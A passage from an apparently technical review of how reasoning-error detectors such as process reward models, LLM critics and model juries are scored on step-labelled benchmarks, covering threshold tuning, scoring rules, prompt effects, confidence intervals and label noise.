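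Finally, a detector's score can depend on which model wrote the traces. In the experiments by Pandit and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85% of those in GPT-5's. It was also worst at finding errors in its own solutions. GPT-5 accepted correct steps at about the same rate for all three models that wrote solutions. A developer who wants a model to check its own work should therefore look at its score on its own traces, because an average over several models' traces can be too favourable.

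### Choosing a threshold without using the test labels

Raising a process reward model's threshold makes it flag more steps, which catches more errors but also causes more false alarms. In the first-error task, too high a threshold can reduce accuracy even on flawed traces, because the detector flags a correct step before it reaches the incorrect one.

The fair method is to choose the threshold on one set of labelled traces and score the detector on another. Zheng and colleagues came close to this with the two Skywork models on ProcessBench. They chose the threshold with the highest F1 on the grade-school part, then used it for the other three parts. This makes the grade-school score slightly too high, and also the average that includes it. The other three scores aren't inflated in this way, because their labels weren't used to choose the threshold. They may be a little low, since a threshold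 that suits easy problems may not suit hard ones.

Lee and colleagues, by contrast, chose the threshold with the best F1 on each dataset they evaluated. The labels that determined the score thus also determined the threshold. Here is an invented example of how much difference this can make. It gives a detector's accuracy on flawed traces, its accuracy on clean ones, and the resulting balanced F1:

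| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 60%, 80%, F1 68.6 | 66%, 50%, F1 56.9 |
| Hard problems | 20%, 85%, F1 32.4 | 38%, 60%, F1 46.5 |

A researcher who chooses the threshold on the easy problems uses 0.5 throughout and reports an average of 50.5. With the same detector, a researcher who picks the best threshold for each set uses 0.5 and then 0.8, and reports 57.6. The higher figure measures how well the detector could do if it were tuned on labelled traces like the new ones, but users often don't have those labels.

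Chance adds to the inflation. If several thresholds are equally good in general, one will still look best on a particular dataset because of the traces it happens to contain. This effect is largest on small datasets.

The choice of threshold probably did less harm to comparisons among the models that Lee and colleagues trained themselves, since each got the same advantage. The comparison with two older process reward models is less even, because Lee and colleagues copied those scores from Zheng and colleagues, who used the models' right-or-wrong predictions without tuning a threshold. Some of the copied scores also differ from the originals. For Math-Shepherd, one of the older models, the new paper gives 33.9 on MATH and 19.8 on Omni-MATH, while the original table has 29.5 and 23.8.

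The AUC doesn't need a threshold, so it can help check how much a result depends on one. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen right step a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, the PAV model had the highest F1 of the four main models that Lee and colleagues compared, at 43.8, but the lowest AUC, at 0.757. The highest AUC was 0.766, so the models were nearly equal on AUC. This is some reason to doubt the PAV model's lead in F1, which appears only after choosing a threshold. However, the two measures also test different things, since the F1 is for finding the first error, while the AUC covers every step and treats all steps after the first error as wrong.

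Tuning on a small dataset also leaves fewer traces for scoring. Pandit and colleagues drew 100 of Hard2Verify's 200 solutions at random and tried 17 thresholds on them, from 0.1 to 0.9. For each process reward model, they kept the threshold that gave the best balance across the three tasks. They found that scores could vary considerably with the threshold.

The published percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B correspond to 10 of 18 clean solutions and 23 of 82 flawed ones, so they seem to come from 100 solutions, very few of them clean. The paper doesn't say whether these are the 100 used for tuning or the other 100. If they are the tuning half, the process reward models are even weaker on Hard2Verify than their somewhat inflated scores suggest. If they are the other half, the tuning was fair, but the critics were tested on a slightly different set, all 200 solutions.

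Anyone who has to tune and test on the same dataset can divide it into five parts, choose the threshold on four and test on the fifth, then repeat this until every part has been used for testing. All traces for the same problem should go in the same part. Hard2Verify has up to three solutions to each problem, so a random split would usually put solutions to the same problem in both the tuning and test data.

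### Repeated use of the same few sets

A research group can gradually fit its method to a test set even if it never tunes a threshold on the test labels. Each time the group changes the method in response to a test score, it uses a little information about the labels, so the version it keeps is partly fitted to those particular traces.

Critics have no threshold to set, but they involve many other choices. Wang and colleagues tried several dozen combinations of panel members, panel sizes, moderators and ways of merging verdicts, nearly all on the same 200 traces. They reported the whole range, and their main results don't use the best-scoring moderators. With the large open models, for example, their standard moderator scored 80.2 and the best one scored 82.3. They also kept their own prompt for GPT-5.4, although it scored 1.4 points lower than the original. Quoting only the score of the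 best combination in their tables would be less careful, because some of its lead is probably luck.

One panel beat its best member by 13.0 points on Hard2Verify and by 5.8 points on DeltaBench. Testing it on a second dataset was the right way to check whether the gain carried over. The smaller gain could mean that some of the Hard2Verify gain was specific to that dataset, but differences in the datasets' traces and labels could also explain it.

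The small number of datasets makes this problem worse, because many groups depend on the same ones. Han et al., Lee et al., Ding et al. and Xie et al. all used ProcessBench to compare ways of labelling training data. Even if each group was careful, researchers are more likely to publish a method if it beats the previous best score. Suppose 20 groups each test an equally good detector on Hard2Verify, and chance alone moves each score by about 1.5 points, which is typical of the better detectors there. If the scores varied independently, the highest of the 20 would on average be almost three points above the true value. Detectors tend to make mistakes on the same traces, so the real effect is probably smaller, but it grows as researchers try more methods.

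With plenty of datasets, a group could develop a detector on one and save another for a single final test. In mathematics, ProcessBench and Hard2Verify can serve these purposes. Long, raw reasoning traces have no such pair, because DeltaBench is the only large set with labels made by people. A group that needs a trustworthy result could label a small set of its own and run each detector on it once. No model can have been trained on the new labels. At the speed of Hard2Verify's annotators, labelling 20 written-up solutions would take about 50 hours of expert time. Twenty traces are too few to separate similar detectors, but they are enough to reveal a collapse like Llama's.

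## Turning a detector's findings into a comparable score

A critic usually describes the errors it finds in words, while a dataset has only a right or wrong label for each step. To score the critic, researchers have to convert its descriptions into the same kind of labels. They do this in different ways, and the choice of method can change a score by more than the gap between two competing detectors.

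### From a finding to a step verdict

The prompt that Wang and colleagues give their critics includes an example of a good finding. The example concerns a trace that estimates the energy needed to grind particles from 1 mm to 0.05 mm. Step 14 cites Rittinger's law, under which the energy is proportional to 1/D₂ − 1/D₁, where D₁ and D₂ are the starting and final sizes. But the step uses 1/√D₂, and step 17 relies on this to get a factor of about 4.5 instead of 19. The finding cites and quotes both steps, explains the mistake and rates it "fatal".

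For scoring, this finding becomes a "wrong" verdict on step 14 and another on step 17. Steps not cited in any finding count as "right". The explanation and quotations don't affect the score, so a critic that flagged step 14 for a nonexistent unit error would get the same credit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure only whether a critic finds the steps that contain errors.

The result also depends on where the steps begin and end. Wang and colleagues keep each dataset's own boundaries, so the finding would produce two verdicts on Hard2Verify. On DeltaBench, which has labels on whole sections, it would produce only one if both steps fell in the same section. *When the Chain Breaks* instead treats every sentence as a step. Its detector skips sentences that make no checkable claim, such as "This seems reasonable." Keeping such sentences in a test set inflates specificity,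 because almost any detector will pass them.

Researchers also have to decide how serious a finding must be to count as an error. Wang and colleagues' critics rate each finding neutral, minor, major or fatal, and all but the neutral ones count as errors. The ratings reflect how much harm a flaw would do in training data. A wrong formula is fatal because a model could learn it, while a mistake in one calculation is only major. Counting only fatal findings would therefore mark steps with plain arithmetic errors as correct.

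The severity cutoff can remove many flags. In the raw reasoning that Wang and colleagues collected from Nemotron 3 Super, their panel flagged 8,654 steps as minor or worse. Excluding minor errors leaves about 80% of those flags, and counting only fatal errors leaves 43%.

A low cutoff suits Hard2Verify because its annotators had to record every error, however small. But the critics' prompt also lists informal language as a minor flaw, so a low cutoff would also flag wording that the annotators may well have accepted. The right cutoff can also depend on how a dataset treats corrections. In one Nemotron trace, step 21 falsely claims that a certain kind of set can't contain two consecutive numbers, and step 22 corrects this to three consecutive numbers. The panel rated the error in step 21 minor, so a low cutoff would flag it. That flag is correct if the dataset counts every false statement,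 but it is a false alarm if the labels leave out errors that the model corrected.

Some detectors also flag steps that may be true. The one in *When the Chain Breaks* searches the web for evidence and marks a factual claim as an error if the evidence is missing or contradictory. The researchers chose this rule so that the detector would miss few errors, and they expect users to check the flags. On a dataset that marks only false steps as wrong, each true claim flagged for lack of evidence would count as a false alarm.

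The last choice is how to treat propagated errors. Hard2Verify labels them as wrong, and Wang and colleagues' prompt matches this by instructing the critic to flag every such step with the same severity as the original error. A critic that reports only where a mistake starts may be more useful to someone correcting the trace, but it gets lower recall.

### The same findings scored two ways

Suppose the grinding trace has 20 steps. Step 14 contains the wrong formula, step 17 uses it, steps 18 to 20 build on the result, and the other steps are right. A critic reports "steps 14 and 17, wrong formula, major" and "step 6, rounding, minor", but the rounding in step 6 is acceptable. The table scores these two findings under two sets of choices.

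| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Severity that counts | Minor and above | Major and above |
| Propagated errors | Wrong | Not counted as wrong |
| Steps labelled wrong | 14, 17, 18, 19, 20 | 14 |
| Steps flagged | 6, 14, 17 | 14, 17 |
| Recall | 2 of 5 (40%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Specificity | 14 of 15 (93%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Precision | 2 of 3 (67%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| F1 | 50 | 67 |
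| Balanced F1 | 56 | 97 |

Balanced F1 rises by 41 points, although the critic's output doesn't change. Nearly all of the increase comes from the rule on propagated errors. Changing only that rule would raise the score from 56 to 94, while changing only the severity cutoff would raise it to 57. The size of the increase also depends on the metric, since F1 rises by only 17 points between the same two columns.

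If the critic had followed an instruction to flag every dependent step, it would also have flagged steps 18 to 20. It would then have scored 97 under the first set of choices and 88 under the second. Part of a detector's score can therefore come from a prompt that matches the annotators' rules rather than from skill at finding errors.

If we divide the trace into four sections of five steps each and keep the first set of choices, sections 3 and 4 are wrong and the critic flags sections 2, 3 and 4. Recall is 100%, but specificity drops to 50% because the one false alarm falls on one of only two correct sections. Balanced F1 is 67.

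In the first-error task, the critic gets the whole trace wrong because its earliest flag is the minor finding on step 6. It gets no credit for flagging step 14, the correct answer. If only major and fatal findings count, its earliest flag is on step 14, so it gets the trace right. These differences in score would be smaller over a whole dataset, because some traces have no dependent steps and some have no false alarms.

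### Asking for the first error or working it out

A critic can do the first-error task by naming the first wrong step directly or by judging every step, in which case its first "wrong" verdict becomes the answer. Pandit and colleagues tried both methods with 23 critics on Hard2Verify. Compared with direct naming, using step verdicts raised Balanced F1 for 12 critics and lowered it for the other 11.

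We can work out from their published averages how many solutions each critic got right. In the table, the first number is for the direct question and the second is for step verdicts.

| Critic | Clean solutions passed (of 42) | First errors located (of 158) | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33 → 36 | 99 → 107 | 69.7 → 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 → 34 | 83 → 81 | 52.5 → 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22 → 38 | 63 → 67 | 45.3 → 57.8 |
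| Seed-OSS-36B | 37 → 41 | 48 → 32 | 45.2 → 33.6 |

Pandit and colleagues suggest that judging every step makes a critic inspect each one more closely, which helps strong models find errors. This may explain why GPT-5 located eight more first errors. But Gemini located two fewer, and its 10-point gain came entirely from passing more clean solutions. When prompted directly, it had reported an error in almost half of the clean solutions. Seed-OSS also passed more clean solutions, but it had little room to improve there, and it located 16 fewer errors.

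The prompt can also affect whether one critic looks better than another. gpt-oss-20b and Seed-OSS score almost the same when asked directly, but 24 points apart when asked for step verdicts. Any claim that one critic is better at finding the first error should therefore include the prompt used. Each prompt seems to have been run only once, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

This choice doesn't exist for process reward models, which always score every step. Pandit and colleagues' main results compare them with critics that answered the direct question. If the critics' step verdicts were used instead, GPT-5 would be further ahead of the process reward models, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct would be further behind, with its score falling from 16.4 to 10.7.

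They advise finding out which prompt works better for each critic. This is sensible for someone who has separate labelled traces to try the prompts on, but choosing the better prompt on the test set would inflate the score, much as tuning a threshold there does.

### The same model in two papers

Both papers test the open model gpt-oss-120b on the same dataset and the every-step task, at the highest reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works before answering. Pandit and colleagues report a balanced F1 of 74.6. Wang and colleagues ran the model alone four times and got scores from 65.4 to 69.3.

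The model accepted correct steps at similar rates in the two papers, 94.5% in Pandit and colleagues' test and about 93% to 94% in Wang and colleagues' runs. But it caught 62% of the errors in the first paper and 50% to 55% in the second.

The prompts could explain this. Pandit and colleagues ask for a yes or no on every step. Wang and colleagues ask for a list of defects, and instruct the critic to rate each finding's specificity from 1 to 5 and drop anything below 4. If the critic can't say exactly what is wrong with a suspicious step, it still has to give a verdict under the first prompt, but it can leave the step out under the second, and the omission counts as passing the step.

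But the prompt may not have caused the difference in scores, because other things may have differed too, such as the sampling settings or how the researchers treated unusable responses. Random variation between runs is a less likely explanation, since Wang and colleagues' four runs are within 4 points of each other and Pandit and colleagues' score is more than 5 points above the best of them.

Reasoning effort alone can produce a gap of this size. In Pandit and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-120b scored 61.5 at low effort, 13 points lower than at high effort. A paper that reports a score for "gpt-oss-120b" without the effort setting omits a detail that affects the score as much as switching models often does.

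Wang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running GPT-5.4 with both prompts themselves, which left fewer other differences. It scored 85.3 with the Hard2Verify prompt and 83.9 with their own. The gap of 1.4 points is smaller than the spread between runs of gpt-oss-120b, so it doesn't show that either prompt is better for GPT-5.4. We also can't infer much from it about weaker models, because in the first-error results a single change of prompt helped some critics and hurt others. To find out whether the prompt lowers gpt-oss-120b's score, someone would have to run that model several times with each prompt.

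The panel's apparent gain depends on which single run it is compared with. A panel of three gpt-oss-120b runs scored 82.3, which is 13.0 points above its best member but only 7.7 above the single run in Pandit and colleagues' paper. The smaller gain isn't necessarily the right one either, because the panel might also score higher if its members used the Hard2Verify prompt.

### How DeltaBench counts errors

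He et al. describe DeltaBench's scores as measuring how well a detector identifies "error sections", but the scoring code also counts "unuseful" sections as wrong, even if everything in them is true. Scoring against the error labels alone would better test a defect detector, and it would avoid the usefulness labels, on which the annotators agreed less.

DeltaBench also uses a different metric, macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the individual traces and so gives each trace equal weight, however many sections it has. Suppose one trace has a single wrong section and a detector finds it, while another has ten and the detector finds one, with no false alarms in either. The F1 scores are 100 and 18, so macro-F1 is 59. If we pool the sections instead, the detector has found 2 of 11 errors, and F1 is 31.

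He et al. chose macro-F1 because correct sections greatly outnumber incorrect ones. Wang et al. report macro-F1 alongside their own pooled metrics, and which detector scores best depends on the metric.

| Detector | Balanced F1 | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.8 | 61.3 | 47.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b jury, after discussion | 61.5 | 60.0 | 47.9 |
| Every section that any of the three runs flagged | 61.7 | 61.9 | 48.2 |
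| Sections that at least two of the three flagged | 54.0 | 76.4 | 38.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.4 | 66.7 | 43.4 |

GPT-5.4 is slightly ahead of the jury on balanced F1, and the jury is slightly ahead on macro-F1. Both leads are under one point, too small to mean much. The ranking reverses on accuracy, where majority voting is more than 15 points ahead of both because it flags few sections and most sections count as correct. A detector that flagged nothing would score even higher, at about 89%.

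Process reward models need another rule to turn their scores into verdicts. He and colleagues doubted that a threshold from a dataset of short solutions would work on long traces, so they flag a section if its score is more than one standard deviation below the dataset's average. This avoids tuning the threshold on the test labels, but it makes the verdict on a section depend on the other traces. A section that scores 0.6 passes if the average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.2, but is flagged if they are 0.9 and 0.1.

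The cutoff rule may account for much of Skywork-PRM-7B's poor result, a macro-F1 of only 2.2. He et al. also checked how often the section each model scored lowest was wrong, which doesn't require a threshold. Skywork's lowest-scoring section was wrong in 32% of traces, compared with 13% for a process reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on DeepSeek data, even though that model had a much higher macro-F1 of 12.0.

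### Why precision differs so much between datasets

The gpt-oss-120b jury has a precision of 80.8% on Hard2Verify and 16.8% on DeltaBench. It would be natural to conclude that the jury's flags are almost five times as reliable on olympiad proofs. But precision also depends on how common errors are:

precision = R × p / (R × p + (1 − S) × (1 − p)),

where R is recall, S is specificity and p is the share of steps that count as wrong.

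On Hard2Verify, p is 42%. Wang and colleagues don't give p for DeltaBench, but we can solve the formula for it. The jury's recall there is 63.6%, its specificity is 59.6%, and its precision is 16.8%, so p is about 11%. The figures for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 give the same result.

A detector that flags steps at random would have a precision of 42% on Hard2Verify and 11% on DeltaBench. To separate this effect from the jury's performance, we can keep its recall and specificity from one dataset and use the error rate from the other:

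| | 42% of steps wrong | 11% of steps wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recall and specificity from Hard2Verify (78.6%, 86.4%) | 81% | 43% |
| Recall and specificity from DeltaBench (63.6%, 59.6%) | 53% | 17% |

If the jury performed as well on DeltaBench as on Hard2Verify, its precision would still fall from 81% to 43% because DeltaBench has a lower error rate. That is more than half of the actual drop, which is from 81% to 17%. The jury also does worse on DeltaBench, but this is clearer from its recall and specificity than from its precision.

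The 11% is surprisingly low. He et al. report that on average 27% of a trace's reasoning isn't useful, so we would expect the sections that aren't useful to exceed 11% on their own. The two figures may come from different samples of traces or be averaged differently. Some sections may also have no labels and count as right in Wang et al.'s calculation.

DeltaBench's scoring code also ignores any flag after the last annotated section, which fits that possibility. When Wang and colleagues pool the jury's verdicts over all traces, F1 is 26.6 by their own method and 45.2 by DeltaBench's. If recall is the same in both, precision rose from 17% to about 35%, which means the code discarded more than 60% of the jury's false alarms.

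Some of those discarded flags may have been correct. The jury is prompted to flag every section that depends on an earlier error, but DeltaBench has no explicit rule for such sections, so its annotators may have left many of them unmarked. Reading a sample of the discarded flags would show how many are real errors. Until someone does this, the 17% precision is weak evidence that five out of six of the jury's flags on long traces are wrong.

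### What to report and when to rerun a baseline

Pandit and colleagues publish the accuracy on right and wrong steps for every detector, along with their prompts, which is why it was possible to work out the counts for Gemini and Seed-OSS. A paper makes its numbers reusable if it gives:

- the traces it scored, and what happened to empty or unreadable responses
- the step boundaries, and how findings map onto them
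- the rules for propagated errors, corrected errors and sections that are true but unhelpful
- the severity cutoff or score threshold, and how the researchers chose it
- the full prompt, the exact model version, the reasoning effort and the sampling settings
- the number of wrong steps flagged, wrong steps passed, right steps flagged and right steps passed

The four counts are enough to calculate every pooled metric, but macro-F1 and first-error scores require the verdicts on each trace. Publishing the detector's raw output is better still, because it lets other researchers apply their own severity cutoff or label rule.

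With this information, researchers can often reuse an old baseline without running the model again. If only the metric differs, the counts are enough. If a new paper leaves out some traces or uses another severity cutoff, they can rescore the saved output. But they need to rerun the baseline if the prompt, the step boundaries shown to the detector, the model version or the reasoning effort has changed. They also need to rerun it under a new rule for propagated errors if the old prompt told the detector to follow a different one.

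On DeltaBench, Wang and colleagues' jury scored 7 points higher than GPT-4-turbo, the best critic in He and colleagues' paper, which had a macro-F1 of 40.8. But the jury used a different prompt, and its score leaves out ten of the longest traces. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to their prompt format and their rule on propagated errors. Running GPT-4-turbo with the jury's prompt on the same traces would show how large that part is.

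They were more careful with the process reward models on Hard2Verify. They gave the range of published scores for the strongest ones as background, without ranking the jury against any particular model. Giving published scores as background is also the best option when a company has withdrawn an older model and nobody can run it.

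## Deciding whether one detector beats another

Even when two detectors are scored on the same traces by the same rules, the one with the higher score may not be the better detector. The gap may come from the particular traces in the test set, wrong labels, the number of variants of a detector someone tried, or unequal compute. All four matter in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, who claim that a jury of cheap open models detects reasoning defects better than most leading commercial models.

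### The jury and its controls

Jury members list defects independently. Then either a single model merges the lists (consolidation) or the members debate them. The consolidation prompt describes the findings as unverified leads and tells the model to check each one against the trace, merge duplicates and add anything the members missed.

In the debate version, the moderator chooses who speaks next and which disagreement to address. Every member speaks at least once per round. The debate ends when a full round brings no new argument, everyone agrees, or the arguments start to repeat. The final verdict includes a defect if a majority endorsed it, or if one member raised it and nobody contested it.

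These are the results on Hard2Verify in the every-step task. The first four rows use gpt-oss-120b, and "union" means a step counts as wrong if any of the three runs flagged it.

| Detector | Balanced F1 | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run (average of three) | 68.2 | 53.7 | 85.4 |
| Majority vote of three runs | 67.4 | 52.4 | 87.2 |
| Union of three runs | 80.2 | 74.1 | 80.8 |
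| Three runs with debate | 82.3 | 78.6 | 80.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, one run | 73.7 ± 3.7 | 62.5 | 81.7 |
| GPT-5.4, one run | 83.9 ± 2.8 | 82.8 | 78.8 |

The union is the most informative control because it involves no discussion. It accounts for 12 of the 14 points by which the debating jury beats an average single run. Consolidation scored 80.3, almost the same as the union. Of the six juries Wang and colleagues tested, debate beat the union in four and lost in two, with an average lead of one point.

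They acknowledge that the gain comes mainly from pooling independent findings. They think debate is still useful because it turns overlapping and contradictory findings into one list with evidence. That may be true, but their scoring ignores explanations and evidence, so these results can't confirm it.

### Why pooling helps when voting doesn't

Suppose each of three independent runs has a 50% chance of catching a certain error. At least one run catches it 87.5% of the time, but two or more catch it only 50% of the time, so a majority vote is no better than a single run. For a harder error that each run catches 30% of the time, at least one run catches it 66% of the time and a majority only 22%.

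Runs of the same model aren't independent, because they miss many of the same errors. Three independent runs with an average recall of 54% would together catch about 90% of the errors, but the actual runs together caught 74%. Combining the runs also combined their false alarms, wrongly flagging about 13% of the correct steps, compared with 7% for a single run. The higher recall was worth the extra false alarms for gpt-oss-120b, which flags too few steps on its own. But pooling GPT-5.4's findings with those of four weaker models gave a score of 81.5, lower than GPT-5.4 got alone.

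Pandit and colleagues had earlier found that taking a majority vote over many runs of a critic barely helps. They sampled 32 verdicts per trace from gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, then took majority votes over random draws of 4 to 16. The score stayed close to that of a single run, while raising the reasoning effort to high lifted it from 59.7 to 70.9. They suggest that checking steps is a sequential task, so thinking more about each step helps more than making many rushed judgements.

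The jury results suggest another explanation, that majority voting is the wrong way to combine the runs. Voting failed there too, but the union of the same three runs gained 12 points. However, the union might not have helped in the earlier experiment, since hasty runs of a smaller model may produce too many false alarms.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found the same contrast when judging whole proofs. They used 300 solutions from IMO-GradingBench, a set of olympiad proofs graded by human experts. Majority voting made almost no difference, but rejecting a proof whenever any check found an error helped steadily more as the number of checks grew. Their best method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. It raised GPT-5-mini's balanced F1 from 78.0 to 84.9, but the share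 of correct proofs the model accepted fell from 92.3% to 85.7%.

### How much a score depends on the traces

The 200 traces in Hard2Verify are a sample of those a detector could be run on, and another 200 would give a somewhat different score. Wang and colleagues use a bootstrap to estimate how much the score would vary. They draw 200 traces at random from the original 200, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They calculate balanced F1 on this new set and repeat the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, which is 83.9 ± 2.8 for GPT-5.4.

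In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, where a formula gives the same answer. Balanced F1 combines two rates that both vary from sample to sample, so the bootstrap is a sensible choice for it.

Comparisons between detectors should sample whole traces instead of single steps, because steps in one trace aren't independent. A detector that misses an early mistake will probably also miss the later steps that depend on it, so all those labels together provide little more information than one would.

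A standard formula estimates how much information is left. If each trace has m steps, and the correlation between a detector's successes on two steps of the same trace is ρ, then n steps are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Hard2Verify has 1,860 steps, with 9.3 per trace on average. If we assume a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 8.3 × 0.3 = 3.49, and the 1,860 steps count as about 530. An interval that treated the steps as independent would be too narrow by a factor of almost 1.9.

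The published intervals allow a rough check on the assumed correlation of 0.3. If all steps were independent, GPT-5.4's recall and specificity would give an interval of about ± 1.7. The published interval is 1.6 times as wide, which implies a correlation of about 0.2 and makes the steps equivalent to roughly 700 independent ones. The same calculation gives a slightly lower correlation for Opus and nearly 0.3 for Gemma 4 31B, one of the weaker open models. The assumed value is therefore roughly right, though a little high for strong detectors.

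Miller found similar effects in other evaluations. In a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error (the typical variation of a score between samples) tripled when he accounted for questions that share a passage. The problem seems to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

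Resampling whole records accounts for correlation between steps in the same solution, but not between solutions to the same problem. Hard2Verify's 200 solutions answer only 80 problems, and if one solution to a problem is hard to check, the others may be too. With 2.5 solutions per problem and a guessed correlation of 0.3 between them, GPT-5.4's interval would widen from ± 2.8 to about ± 3.4. Resampling problems, with all the solutions to each one kept together, would account for this correlation. Wang and colleagues resampled problems in their retry experiment, which used 64 traces per problem, but they resampled records for their Hard2Verify intervals.

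### Comparing two detectors on the same traces

The separate intervals don't directly tell us whether one detector beats another. When both detectors judge the same traces, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, so the difference between them varies less than the scores do. Miller recommends calculating the standard error of the difference itself:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

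where r is the correlation between the two detectors' scores. If r is 0, the formula gives the result for two detectors tested on separate traces.

Wang and colleagues don't give an interval for their three-run jury's score of 82.3. The four juries that mixed different models had intervals of ± 2.5 to ± 3.1 after debate, so ± 3 is a reasonable guess. Wang and colleagues also don't report r, so the table shows the 95% interval for three possible values of r.

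| Comparison | Difference | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury minus Opus 4.6 | +8.6 | ± 4.8 | ± 3.4 | ± 2.2 |
| Jury minus GPT-5.4 | −1.6 | ± 4.1 | ± 2.9 | ± 1.8 |

The jury's lead over Opus is clearly larger than sampling error in every column. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (71.2 ± 3.4) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (69.5 ± 3.7) scored even lower, so the claim that the jury beats these three models holds, at least for olympiad solutions.

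The data don't show whether the jury is better or worse than GPT-5.4. They also don't establish that the two are similar, as Wang and colleagues claim, because in the widest interval GPT-5.4 could be ahead by almost 6 points. To show that two detectors are equally good, researchers should decide in advance how large a gap they would ignore, then check that the whole interval lies within it.

The claim that most of the gain comes from pooling also holds, since the union's 12-point gain is far larger than chance would produce. Whether debate adds anything is less clear. It leads the union by 2.1 points, with an interval of about ± 3 if the correlation r is 0.5 and ± 1.9 if r is 0.8. The correlation is probably high, because both methods start from the same three runs, but settling this requires the verdicts on each trace.

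Anyone who has those verdicts can run a paired bootstrap. They draw a set of problems, calculate both detectors' scores on the traces for those problems, and record the difference. After several thousand draws, they check whether the middle 95% of the differences includes zero.

For a yes-or-no result on each trace, McNemar's test is simpler. Suppose two detectors judge 200 whole responses:

| | B correct | B wrong |
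|---|---|---|
| A correct | 140 | 20 |
| A wrong | 10 | 30 |

Detector A is right on 160 of 200 responses and detector B on 150, a gap of 5 percentage points. On 170 of the responses, both are right or both are wrong, so these don't show which detector is better. The test uses only the other 30, where A alone is right on 20 and B alone on 10. If the detectors were equally good, each would have a 50% chance of being the one that's right on each of these 30. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would then occur about 10% of the time, so this is weak evidence that A is better. A split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would occur less than 2% of the time.

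McNemar's test assumes that cases are independent, so treating 1,860 steps as separate cases would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. The test also overstates the evidence, though to a lesser degree, when several traces come from the same problem.

### What more precision would cost

An interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records. Narrowing GPT-5.4's interval from ± 2.8 to ± 1 would therefore require 2.8² times as many records, or about 1,570. Labelling them at Hard2Verify's rate of roughly 2.5 expert hours per solution would take about 3,900 hours.

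Paired comparisons need fewer records. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.6 points, the gap between the jury and GPT-5.4, we would need about 1,350 records if r is 0.5 and about 540 if r is 0.8. These records would have to come from new problems, because a fourth and fifth solution to each of the existing 80 problems would add much less information.

Running each detector several times on every trace is far cheaper than labelling, and averaging the runs removes some of the noise. Miller gives an example with 198 yes-or-no questions, which is close to the number of whole responses in Hard2Verify. With one answer per question, the smallest gap that a paired test would detect 80% of the time is 13.2 percentage points, and with ten answers it is 7.5. A small arithmetic slip makes him understate the benefit of pairing, and correcting it gives 12.9 and 6.8. Either way, 200 responses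 are too few to reveal a gap of two or three points on the whole-response task, however often the detectors run.

### When the labels are wrong

Wrong labels lower a perfect detector's score by an amount that depends on how common reasoning errors are. Suppose a random 5% of the labels in a set of 1,000 steps are wrong.

| | 42% of steps truly wrong | 11% of steps truly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps with the label "right" | 21 | 5.5 |
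| Right steps with the label "wrong" | 29 | 44.5 |
| All steps with the label "wrong" | 428 | 149 |
| Perfect detector's recall | 93% | 70% |
| Perfect detector's specificity | 96% | 99% |
| Perfect detector's balanced F1 | 95 | 82 |

When few steps are wrong, even a low rate of mislabelling makes a large share of the "wrong" labels false. In the right-hand column, 30% of the "wrong" labels are false, and a perfect detector appears to miss all of those steps.

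The left column matches Hard2Verify and the right one is close to DeltaBench, but for DeltaBench the 11% is the share of sections labeled wrong. If 5% of the labels are flipped, only about 7% of the sections are truly wrong, and a perfect detector would score 73. The low scores on DeltaBench, all near 60, may therefore be closer to the highest achievable score than they look.

The best detectors have stayed near 85 on Hard2Verify. A perfect detector would get that score if about one label in seven were wrong at random. That error rate seems high for labels that went through three rounds of review, so the best detectors probably still make real mistakes.

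Random mislabelling shrinks the gap between two detectors but seldom reverses their order. A true gap of 10 points in balanced accuracy would appear as about 9 points in the left column and 7 in the right. Real labelling mistakes are probably not random, though. Annotators are most likely to miss subtle errors, which strong detectors are most likely to find, so the strongest detectors' scores fall the most.

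Huang and colleagues found signs of this in IMO-GradingBench. They read a model's objections to proofs that it had rejected but the human graders had marked fully correct.

| Model | Cases reviewed | Critical error in the proof | Minor error | Unfounded objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

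For the first three models, 27 of the 50 apparent false alarms pointed to a critical error that the graders had missed. Nearly all of the weak Qwen model's apparent false alarms were indeed false. Huang and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks are no longer reliable for the strongest models.

The review covers only disputed cases, so we can't use it to estimate what share of all the labels is wrong. Some proofs may also appear under more than one model. The reviewers had an interest in the outcome, since each critical error they confirmed made their own method look better. The counts come from IMO-GradingBench and aren't direct evidence about Hard2Verify, whose annotators worked step by step under stricter instructions.

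Reviewing only one detector's disputed flags biases the comparison toward that detector, because any resulting correction will raise its score. To compare two detectors, reviewers should check the disputed steps of both without knowing which detector flagged which step.

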